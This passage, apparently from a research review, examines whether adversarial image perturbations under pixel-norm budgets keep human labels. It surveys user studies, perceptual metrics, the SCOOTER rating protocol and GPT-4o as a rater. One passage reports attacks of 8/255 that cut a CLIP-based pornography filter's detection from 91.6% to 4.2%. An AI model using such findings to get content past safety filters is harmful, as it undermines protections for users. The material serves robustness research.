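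|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | median of 25 pixels when successful | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

Twenty-five pixels are about 3% of an MNIST image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded in changing the label more than twice as often as the automated search, so there were many possible changes that the search did not find. The automated figures are therefore better read as minimums. At 0.3, editing by hand gave little advantage.

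The contrast left in the image probably explains much of the difference between the two budgets. MNIST digits are mostly white strokes on black. With a budget of 0.4, an editor can dim an unwanted stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the background from 0 to 0.4, leaving a contrast of only 0.2. With a budget of 0.3, the remaining contrast is 0.4, so the old digit is harder to hide.

The edits show that the budget contains images with other labels, but these percentages don't measure how often a gradient-based attack produces one. The program's and the researcher's edits were meant to change the label, whereas an attack is only meant to raise a classifier's loss. The edits do matter for robust models, which often kept the old answer when people had switched to a new one.

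*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) gives an example of an even smaller edit, in which changing one pixel turns a picture of a 6 into a 5. The overall ℓ2 change is less than 1%. This is an illustration without a user study, but it shows that a single pixel can change the digit by opening or closing a loop.

### Can people still name the image?

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people in the United States for three studies, one for each of ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The studies compared people who saw only unaltered images, people who saw images attacked to fool a network, and people who saw images altered by a similar distance to mislead both people and the network. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from a list of ten labels. Nobody saw two versions of an image, so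 nobody could work out the label from an easier copy.

In the ℓ0 study, the attack on the network changed 4.9% of an MNIST image's pixels on average. A member of the team made the misleading versions by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 and structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images. Sharif and colleagues steered the ordinary attacks towards high SSIM with the original and the misleading ones towards low SSIM. The table shows how often people chose the original image's correct label.

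| Data and budget | Unaltered | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0 of about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In each row, images at about the same distance from the originals differ greatly in how well people can name them. People read the digits attacked with ℓ0 as accurately as clean ones, but almost never gave the hand-edited digits their original label. The small drop in the middle column of the ℓ2 study was not statistically significant, but the drop in the ℓ∞ study was, even though that attack was designed to preserve similarity.

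The low scores in the last column mean different things for the digits and for CIFAR-10. People who saw the misleading digits had an average confidence of 4.19 on a five-point scale, nearly as high as those who saw clean ones. These edits mostly produced convincing pictures of other digits. On the misleading CIFAR-10 images, average confidence fell to about 3, from above 4 on the originals. Many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than clearly turning into another class. An image that people cannot recognise has also lost its label, so both kinds of change make an attack infeasible.

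The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the common budget of 8/255. An ℓ2 change of 6 is more than three times the largest ℓ2 change possible within 8/255 on these images. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, although lower thresholds may also stop attacks from fooling the network. They also caution that their results do not show that published attacks were perceptible. An attack can produce harmless-looking images even when its budget allows more noticeable changes.

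The opposite case, in which images look alike but have very different pixel values, is easier to produce. Sharif and colleagues reproduce small photographs of a dog and a horse that someone had slightly rotated and shifted. They look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 pixel values differ, the ℓ2 distance is at least 15.83, and at least one value has changed by 0.87 or more. Being close under an ℓp norm is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for looking similar.

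SSIM also fails in both directions. The rotated horse has an SSIM of only 0.36 with its original, where 1 would mean identical. But when Sharif and colleagues swapped another person's face into a portrait, the SSIM was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original portrait. Combining two measures does not necessarily fix this. If an image must pass both tests, one that looks the same as the original may still fail. If passing either test is enough, the combined test accepts every image that one of them wrongly accepts.

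### When do people first notice a change?

People can often see changes that are far too small to affect the label. In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) therefore tested the stricter requirement that people cannot detect the change at all. They had surveyed 32 papers on attacks, 27 of which used pixel norms. Half of those 27 used them because other papers had, and another fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

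Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels square, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until they could just notice it. They repeated this for ten patterns of change on each photograph. Eight patterns were simple, such as altering one red value, scattered dots, a box in the centre or the whole image. The other two came from FGSM and PGD attacks on the Inception V3 network. The researchers also included trials in which the image became very noisy at step 20, and kept only the 42 of 68 participants who always stopped within two steps of that point.

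If a distance measure matched perception, every just-noticeable change to a photograph would have the same size, whatever its pattern. For each pattern, Sen and colleagues took the median threshold among participants who noticed a change, then divided the largest median by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. The table shows the range of this ratio across the three photographs.

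| Measure | Largest threshold ÷ smallest threshold |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 46,460 to 499,559 |
| ℓ2 | 90 to 143 |
| ℓ3 | 11 to 18 |
| ℓ∞ | 14.0 to 14.3 |
| Earth mover's distance | 42,919 to 68,457 |
| 1 − SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 |
| ℓ2 between network representations | 381 to 683 |

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and ℓ3 is the cube root of the sum of their cubes. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The last row compares the internal activity of Inception V3 on the two images.

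The very large ratios partly reflect the choice of patterns. In this experiment, altering one value could produce an ℓ1 change of at most 128, while moving all 268,203 values by one level produces a change of 268,203. The network measure was also at a disadvantage because two of the patterns came from attacks on that same network. On the macaw photograph, the just-noticeable PGD change moved the network's representation by 13.6, compared with 1.8 for scattered red dots. Many participants never noticed the changes to a single value, and the table leaves those trials out. Including them still gave ratios of at least 5.7 for every measure.

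Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, an earlier version of the study, used a comparison that does not depend on how many values change. If a pattern moves s values by a levels each, its ℓp norm is

a · s^(1/p)

Two patterns with the same s and a therefore have the same norm for every p. On the cat photograph, changes to 288 red values around the eyes became noticeable at a median of 37 levels, while changes to 288 scattered red values became noticeable at 62. No choice of p makes these two thresholds equal. Colour also mattered. On the panda photograph, scattered changes to the red channel alone became noticeable at 57.5 levels, while changes to all three channels of a third as many pixels became noticeable at 31.

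In another comparison, the larger change was harder to see. Participants noticed a change to a box in the middle of the panda photograph at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to every pixel only at a median of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black-and-white animal.

### Images wrongly excluded or included

A fixed limit on pixel changes can rule out changes people don't notice and allow others they do. Sen and colleagues illustrate both errors with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a common choice in the literature.

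A typical person did not notice a change to an 8 × 12 pixel box in the cat photograph until its pixel values had moved by 35. Inception V3 began to classify the photograph as a lynx at 20. An attacker could use a change between 20 and 35 to fool the network unnoticed, but the budget excludes these images. Sen and colleagues call this exclusion a type I error. It is dangerous because a defender may test the classifier thoroughly within the budget and never try these attacks.

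On the panda photograph, participants noticed the FGSM pattern when it changed pixel values by only 4. The perturbation budget therefore includes images that people can tell apart from the original, and including them is a type II error. Sen and colleagues argue that a defender wastes effort on such images because a human inspector would catch them.

Changing the budget reduces one error but increases the other. A budget below 4 would exclude the visible FGSM pattern, but also more of the unnoticed changes to the cat. A budget of 35 would include most of those changes, but also allow far more conspicuous noise on the panda.

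Both errors concern what people notice, so a type II error does not make an adversarial example infeasible. The thresholds may be lower than outside the laboratory, because participants watched the change grow and could step back to the original, while an inspector who sees only the attacked picture has nothing to compare it with. The study's three photographs are enough to show that a measure does not always match perception, but too few to set a budget for photographs in general.

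### Detecting attacks at common budgets

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested complete attacks on more photographs by asking 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original and copies attacked with ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels, and the attacks targeted one of two standard networks.

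People almost always missed the weakest attacks. They identified most of the images attacked at 4/255 or above, and more than 80% of those at 8/255. In the panda experiment, people also first noticed the FGSM pattern at 4/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

That conclusion depends on whether the attacker needs the changes to go unnoticed. The participants knew that some pictures had been altered, had seen examples and were looking for signs of alteration. People who are not expecting an attack would probably notice fewer of the altered pictures. The participants also judged only whether a picture had been altered, so we cannot tell from their answers whether the bird still looked like the same species or the picture still looked similar to the original.

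These results also make it hard to call 8/255 imperceptible in general. Addepalli and colleagues treated it as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, where the images are only 32 pixels wide, but most people could detect it on the larger bird photographs. The random noise in the goldfinch example at the start of this section is stronger still, at 12.5/255. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as imperceptible, but people looking for it might well see it. Their argument depends only on the noisy picture keeping its label, which it does.

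### The case for using norms anyway

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes ℓp norms as the de facto standard in academic work. They are still used. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, is about attacks measured with the ℓ1 norm. The survey by Sen and colleagues suggests that this is partly habit, but norms also have practical advantages.

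A norm is easy to compute, and its value doesn't depend on who computes it. Two teams that test classifiers at 8/255 therefore permit the same images, whereas two panels of human judges might disagree about which images to permit.

Norms also make proofs possible. To certify a classifier at an image x, a researcher proves that its answer is the same for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. That set contains too many images to test one by one, but it has a simple shape, so mathematical methods can bound the network's output over all of it. Nobody has an equally simple formula for "every image that people would still call a frog". Measures learned from human judgements may follow perception more closely, but they are usually neural networks, which makes the set of images within a given distance of x harder to describe.

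Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, accepts that norms are convenient and adds that nearby images share a label more reliably under some norms than others. He searched MNIST for the closest pairs of different digits, leaving out 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair under ℓ0 was a 3 and a 7 that differed in 63 pixels, and the closest under ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9. In both pairs, at least one pixel differed by almost the full range from black to white, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would not be enough to turn one digit into the other. This favours ℓ∞ for separating real digits, but some of Tramèr and colleagues' edited digits, which were not in the dataset, did fall within that budget.

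*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes another argument for ℓ∞, a physical one, to earlier work. Digital devices store each pixel value as one of a limited number of levels, so they cannot register a sufficiently small change to it. The paper calls the choice of ℓ∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because how large a change looks to people also depends on how many pixels it affects.

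The strongest defence of norms is that no change within a small enough budget can move an image into another class, even when the norm matches perception badly. Tramèr and colleagues define the limit, ε*(x), as the size of the smallest change that gives an image x a different class. A budget below ε*(x) leaves out many harmless changes, including small rotations, so a classifier that resists everything within it may still be fragile elsewhere. But the errors an attacker finds within it are real, provided the image is still recognisable.

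Finding ε*(x) requires human labels, and the human studies give only rough guidance. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is too large for about a quarter of the images edited by hand. On photographs, people rarely notice any change at 1/255, so the label is very unlikely to change. At 8/255, most people can see the change when they look for it, but this does not show what label they would give the picture.

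## How is feasibility measured?

Researchers have to ask people what label they would give an attacked image. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, an attack changes its answer on 90 of them, and raters still give the reference label to 45 of those 90. Only those 45 count as classifier mistakes, so the attack's label-preserving success rate is 45 out of 100, or 45%.

Papers on attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is 90% here because it counts every changed answer. The label-preserving share is the proportion of successful attacks that keep the label, here 45 out of 90, or 50%. The rates are related by a simple formula:

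label-preserving success rate = attack success rate × label-preserving share

The table compares this attack (A) with two other invented ones, each on 100 correctly classified images.

| Attack | Answers changed | Label kept as well | Attack success rate | Label-preserving share | Label-preserving success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 50 | 45 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
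| C | 5 | 5 | 5% | 100% | 5% |

A and B expose the same number of mistakes, although A has a much higher attack success rate. C never changes an image's true label, but it seldom fools the classifier, so its 100% label-preservation rate is misleading on its own.

A successful attack is feasible only if the image keeps its label and raters also judge it similar to the original, so the feasible success rate of A or B cannot exceed 45%.

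The count starts from correctly classified images because an attacker could otherwise claim success on a misclassified image without changing it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025), a protocol for rating studies, also excludes images with more than one correct label. For example, one ImageNet photograph shows a teddy bear in a cradle, and both objects are ImageNet classes, so an attack that changes the classifier's label from one to the other has not caused a mistake.

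### What to ask the raters

Researchers have given raters several different tasks, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Task | What the answers show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | Whether the image keeps its label | Whether people can see the change |
| Choose between two labels | Which of the two classes the image resembles more | Whether people would give either label unprompted |
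| Spot the altered image in a pair | Whether people can detect the change | What label the altered image deserves |
| Rate how modified an image looks | Whether the image arouses suspicion | Its label and its similarity to the original |

Suppose an attack adds faint deer features to a picture of a frog. The same person might name it "frog", choose "deer" over "volcano" when those are the only options, pick it out as the altered image in a pair, and rate it "probably modified". These answers are consistent, but we can use only the name to judge whether a classifier that labels the image "deer" is wrong.

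None of the four tasks measures visual closeness directly. In the rating task, people usually do not see the original, so they would give a good rating to an unedited photograph of a deer even if it was supposed to be an attacked version of the frog. To judge closeness, raters need to see the original next to the altered image. They can then rate the similarity, or say which of two altered images is closer to the original.

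### A dispute about options and scoring

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 abstract patterns that a network classified as objects such as "bagel" and "pinwheel". Participants guessed the network's label from two options, the actual label and one drawn at random from the other patterns. They chose correctly 74% of the time, and 98% of them beat chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88% still beat chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classifications of adversarial images are "robustly related".

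In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the same data. They calculated the average share of images on which a person agreed with the network, rather than counting the people whose agreement was above chance.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
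| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Guess the network's label from 48 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 11% | 16% | 89% |

The last two columns differ so much because a person can beat chance with very few matches. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if participants were blindfolded, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so 45% would be counted as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on 24 or more images. The count of people above chance is good evidence that some agreement exists, but it does not show how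 strong the agreement is.

The choice of wrong labels also affects how often people agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues showed new participants ten of the patterns with four labels each. When they drew the three wrong labels at random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When they picked wrong labels that shared visible features with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. In one of these harder sets, the network had classified a pattern with a bright orange curve as "volcano", and the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People could probably use the colour to rule out random labels, but it didn't help them choose between these four.

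Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem, so in one experiment they offered the network's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the network was generally over 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice need not be the hardest alternative for a person. They also found that agreement depended on which images were shown. Another group had generated five patterns for each label, and participants who saw the most convincing of the five agreed with the network well above chance, while those who saw the least convincing agreed significantly less often than chance.

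Most of these patterns never had a reference label, so we can't use the dispute to measure how often attacks preserve one. The altered digits did have reference labels, and the researchers who made them had reported that people kept giving those labels. Zhou and Firestone excluded the original label from the options and asked people which other digit the machine had seen. Both results can be true of the same image, because people can clearly recognize a 4 and still think it looks more like a 7 than a 1.

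As in the experiment with random labels, if the wrong options are all unrelated to the picture, raters can find the reference label by elimination even when they barely recognise the object. The attack will then seem to preserve more labels than it does. The options should include the class the classifier predicts for the attacked image and other classes that look similar. Raters also need a "cannot tell" option, since an attacked image can lose its label without gaining another.

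### Controls

People also mislabel unaltered images. In the ℓ2 study by Sharif and colleagues, participants mislabelled 11% of the attacked images and 7% of the originals, so we cannot attribute all 11% to the attack.

Comparing an attack with random noise of equal size helps to separate the effect of the attack's direction from that of its size. If raters fail to give the original label as often under noise as under the attack, the change is probably just too large for the picture. If they fail only under the attack, the attack has moved the picture towards something else. This comparison is easy for an ℓ∞ attack that moves every pixel value by the full ε, because noise that moves every value up or down by ε at random has the same ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, unless some values reach the end of their range.

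Viewing time also affects the result. In the earlier experiment on time-limited humans, images appeared for about 70 milliseconds, and Dujmović and colleagues report that the attacks lowered people's accuracy by less than 10%. People given more time may not make these mistakes, so studies that use raters to establish the reference label should let them take their time.

Image size matters because people can see more detail in a larger picture. Zhou and Firestone showed every image at its native resolution. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture could make an alteration easier to see, but it could also make the blurry object harder to name.

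Inattentive raters who click at random make labels seem less stable in naming tasks and make attacks seem harder to detect in tasks about spotting alterations. Zhou and Firestone excluded anyone whose median response took less than a second, although their results held without this rule. Rules based on speed can exclude good raters, since faster participants tended to do better in SCOOTER's experiments.

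Finally, raters disagree, so a study needs a rule for turning their answers into one label. Suppose six of ten people call an attacked image of a frog a deer, and four call it a frog. By majority vote, the label has changed. Under Tramèr and colleagues' rule, at least 70% of people must agree on a new label, so this image would not count as changed. If the rule instead required 70% to choose the old label, the image would not count as having kept it. The number of votes for each label is therefore more informative than the final label alone.

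### Guesses and small samples

Some raters who pick the right label from a list have only guessed it. Let r be the share of answers in which the rater recognises the object, and suppose that the other answers are guesses spread evenly over k labels. The expected share of correct answers, p, is

p = r + (1 − r)/k

Solving for r gives

r = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With ten labels and 64% of answers correct, r = (0.64 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.6. This means raters recognised the object 60% of the time and guessed the other 40%, getting a tenth of those guesses right.

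The correction is accurate only if raters who do not recognise the object guess evenly among the labels. If they can rule out five of the ten labels, they guess correctly one time in five, and r falls to (0.64 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.55. In the experiment with four labels, the formula estimates that people recognised the network's class in 33% of their answers when the wrong labels were random, but in only 5% when they were look-alikes. The patterns were identical in both cases, so the correction had clearly not removed the effect of informed guessing.

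Even with perfect raters, a small sample of images gives an uncertain rate. Suppose 10 out of 100 attacked images lose their labels. The observed rate is 10%, but another 100 images might give 6% or 15%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed proportion q among n images, its limits are

[ q + z²/2n ± z·√( q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With q = 0.1 and n = 100, the limits are about 5.5% and 17.4%. With 100 changed labels among 1,000 images, they narrow to 8.3% and 12.0%. If no label changes among 100 images, the interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, so a perfect record on 100 images is still compatible with an attack that changes one label in thirty.

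This calculation treats the images as independent. If ten people each label the same ten images, they give 100 answers about only ten images. Using n = 100 in the formula will usually make the interval too narrow.

### The SCOOTER protocol

SCOOTER is for "unrestricted" attacks, which may recolour or redraw an image without an ℓp budget. Since no budget stands in for the label or the appearance, Fazlija and colleagues build human answers into their definition. Let f be the classifier, P_H(y | x) the share of people who give image x the label y, and R_H(x) a person's rating of how modified x looks. Starting from an image with one correct label that f has classified correctly, the altered image x′ must meet three conditions:

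- Label: the most common human label is the same for both images, so arg max P_H(y | x′) = arg max P_H(y | x).
- Misclassification: the classifier's answer differs from that label, so f(x′) ≠ arg max P_H(y | x′).
- Appearance: the average ratings of altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, so |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ.

The conditions on the label and the misclassification match Suggala and colleagues' definition, with the most common human answer as the reference label. The appearance condition is new. It compares averages over many images, so it describes an attack as a whole rather than any single image. Because it doesn't compare each altered image with its own original, an attack can meet it by producing realistic images that look quite different from the originals.

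The study tests only whether attacked images still look like the original. Participants never name the object, so checking whether the images keep their labels would require a separate naming task.

Fazlija and colleagues recruit participants online and screen them in two steps. People must first correctly identify the digit, or its absence, in all five colour-blindness plates. They then see six pairs of photographs and must spot the altered image in at least five. The researchers made these alterations with a photo editor to avoid training people to recognise a particular attack. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people invited failed the colour test and 16 failed the photo test. After further exclusions, 74 remained.

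Participants who pass rate 106 images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real photographs, fifty are attacked images, and six are attention checks. Three of the checks are obviously corrupted pictures, and the other three contain a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded.

This screening favours people who are good at noticing edits, and the participants know that some pictures are altered, so they are probably more suspicious than ordinary viewers. The exact pass mark seems to matter little, though. In one experiment, also admitting seven people who had spotted only four of the six altered images changed the average rating of the attacked images by only 0.02.

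The experiments need real photographs for comparison because people do not rate them +2 either. Their average rating ranged from 0.59 to 1.03 across the six main experiments, and was lowest when the attacked images shown with them were hardest to spot. An attacked image rated 0.5 could therefore look nearly as real as an ordinary photograph in one experiment and less so in another.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

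A small or noisy study can miss a large difference between attacked and real images, so the lack of a statistically significant difference between their averages does not show that they look the same. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test, which assumes that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin and requires evidence to reject that assumption.

They set the margin at ±0.2 rating points. The procedure, called two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the real images score less than 0.2 above the attacked ones and whether they score less than 0.2 below them. An attack passes only if both tests are significant. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The table shows three invented studies.

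| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant difference? | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.28 to 1.28 | no | −0.16 to 1.16 | no |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | no | −0.03 to 0.13 | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.16 | yes | 0.05 to 0.15 | yes |

The study in the top row finds no significant difference, but only because it is so imprecise that the true gap could be more than a whole point on the scale. The study in the bottom row finds a real difference that is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

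SCOOTER calculates the standard error with a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers about the same images. The model allows for some participants being more suspicious than others and some photographs looking odder than others. None of the six attacks in the main study passed the equivalence test.

The ±0.2 margin is open to question because it is based on how much the average rating can move by chance, not on how large a difference people would notice or care about. Fazlija and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and measured how much the average rating of real images varied. In the most variable experiment, it ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an overall average of 0.92, which is within ±0.2.

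An average rating can also hide a few obvious failures. Suppose 5% of the attacked images look so strange that everyone rates them −2, while the rest score 0.9, like the real photographs. The average falls by only 0.05 × 2.9 = 0.145, which is within the margin, so with enough ratings the attack would pass.

### SSIM and LPIPS

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, mostly because people have to look at the images. An automatic measure is much cheaper and can run inside an attack at every step. Structural similarity (SSIM), which Sharif and colleagues used in their experiments, compares small windows at the same position in two images. For windows a and b, the standard formula is

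SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐb + C₂) / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, and σₐb is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

The covariance depends on which pixels line up. If black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shift sideways by one pixel, every black pixel lines up with a white one. The covariance is then negative and SSIM is close to −1, even though the two patterns look the same. This sensitivity to position helps explain why the slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36 against its original.

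Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the two images inside a trained neural network. The network processes each image separately, and its units respond to features such as edges and textures. LPIPS measures how much these responses differ:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗᵢ(x) − φₗᵢ(x′))‖²

The list φₗᵢ(x) contains the responses at layer l and position i, scaled to length 1, and Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights wₗ multiply the responses one by one and are learned from human judgements of which of two distorted images is closer to an original. A lower value means greater similarity.

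Since LPIPS is built on a neural network, an attacker can use gradients to fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) started with 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted versions, for which all the human raters had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. They then made tiny changes to the closer version until the metric ranked the other one closer. For FGSM, they raised the budget in steps of 0.0001. Every metric they tested was vulnerable to common attacks, including SSIM-type measures that use no neural network. Some images altered to fool LPIPS also fooled other metrics, so an attacker does not always need access to the metric in use.

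These attacks make a metric overestimate the difference between similar images. The opposite error is worse for measuring feasibility, because an attack that must keep LPIPS low could find an image that scores as similar but looks different. A study of CLIP-based metrics shows that this kind of error can occur.

### Metrics from robust CLIP models

CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The angle between two embeddings can measure how different the images are. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies adversarial training to CLIP's image network. One version trains the network to keep an attacked image's embedding close to the embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image.

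They tested metrics on two collections of human similarity judgements. NIGHTS contains large synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects. BAPPS, which Ghildyal and Liu also used, contains small patches of real images with distortions such as blur. The metric has to choose whichever of two images people judged more similar to a reference image. The attack changes the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the metric choose the other one.

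| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS with adversarial training | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

DreamSim combines three networks and is trained on the judgements in the NIGHTS collection. It is slightly more accurate than robust CLIP on clean NIGHTS images, but an attack can reverse nearly all its choices. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but it improved CLIP's agreement with people on both collections. Croce and colleagues suggest that it makes the network rely more on features that are meaningful to people.

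Under attack, the robust metrics do much worse on BAPPS than on NIGHTS. Even the best metric in the table matches human judgments on only 30% of the attacked BAPPS examples, while random guessing would match 50%. This is a serious weakness for work on feasibility, because what most attacks produce is closer to the small distortions of real images in BAPPS than to the changes of pose and colour in NIGHTS.

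Croce and colleagues also built a filter that classifies an image by finding the most similar one in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, it correctly identified 91.6% of pornographic images. After changes of up to 8/255, it identified only 4.2% and matched most of the rest to harmless pictures. The metric therefore placed images with very different content close together. With robust CLIP, the rate fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

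A metric that resists attacks still needs a cut-off, because a feasibility check has to decide whether a single image is close enough to the original, not just which of two images is closer. Researchers would have to set the cut-off from human judgements and check that it works for images and attacks not used to set it.

### How well do metrics and GPT-4o match raters?

Fazlija and colleagues compared the ratings in their study with 15 metrics, including SSIM and LPIPS, that measure how much an altered image differs from its original. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric puts the images in the same order as people do and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.46, for a metric called TOPIQ on one simple recolouring attack. On four of the other five attacks, no metric exceeded 0.17.

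These figures may understate how well the metrics measure visual closeness. Raters saw each image without its original and said how modified it looked, whereas the metrics compared the two versions. A recoloured car could look natural to a rater and still count as a large change by the metrics. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that these metrics cannot replace ratings of realism, but weaker evidence that they measure similarity poorly.

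A vision-language model can take written instructions, so it can do the same task as the raters. Fazlija and colleagues gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o guidelines adapted from the participants' and asked it to rate images from −2 to +2. It rated 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 attacked ones, each in a separate request. A rating counted as correct if it was positive for a real image or negative for an attacked one.

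| Images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 96% |
| Three recolouring attacks | 89% to 95% |
| DiffAttack | 89% |
| ACA | 61% |
| AdvPP | 29% |

The last three attacks use diffusion models to alter images. GPT-4o reliably detected the more conspicuous alterations, but it tended to accept AdvPP's images as real (average rating +0.50), while people tended to find them suspicious (−0.52).

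The model is therefore more useful for rejecting an attack than for approving one. If it flags most of an attack's images and few real photographs, people will probably notice the alterations too. If it accepts the attack's images, human raters still need to check them. Rating 2,966 images with the model cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study, so the model makes sense as a first screen.

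GPT-4o was also asked about realism, so we cannot conclude from its results whether a vision-language model could judge if an attacked frog is still a frog. Newer models may be better at both tasks. But a model that supplies the reference label can also make mistakes on attacked images, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the altered portrait. If it shares a weakness with the classifier under test, both may label the frog a deer, and the study would record a changed label even though people would still see a frog.

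## How often do small-step attacks keep the reference label?

In studies that asked people to label attacked images, the share that kept the reference label ranged from about one in ten to nearly all. The share depends most on which model the attacker targeted, but also on the perturbation budget, the dataset and how long people may look. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly leave the label intact, even with large budgets. Attacks on robust models change it much more often, because the gradients of these models tend to point towards features that people also use, as with the frog that gained deer features.

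Participants in these experiments judged only the labels of attacked images, not whether the images still looked similar to their originals. The share of feasible examples could therefore be lower than the share that kept the reference label.

### Attacks on ordinary models

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, the experimenters attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, in the hope that a pattern that fooled all of them would also affect people. For each image they chose a wrong target class and raised its combined probability, a geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities Pₖ:

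P(y | x) ∝ exp( average over k of log Pₖ(y | x) )

One low value pulls a geometric mean down sharply. If one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, their ordinary average is about 0.45 but their geometric mean is 0.03. The attack therefore had to fool all ten networks, and the experimenters discarded any image that failed to do so. Each step changed pixel values by 2 on the 0–255 scale, up to a total of 32, four times the common limit of 8.

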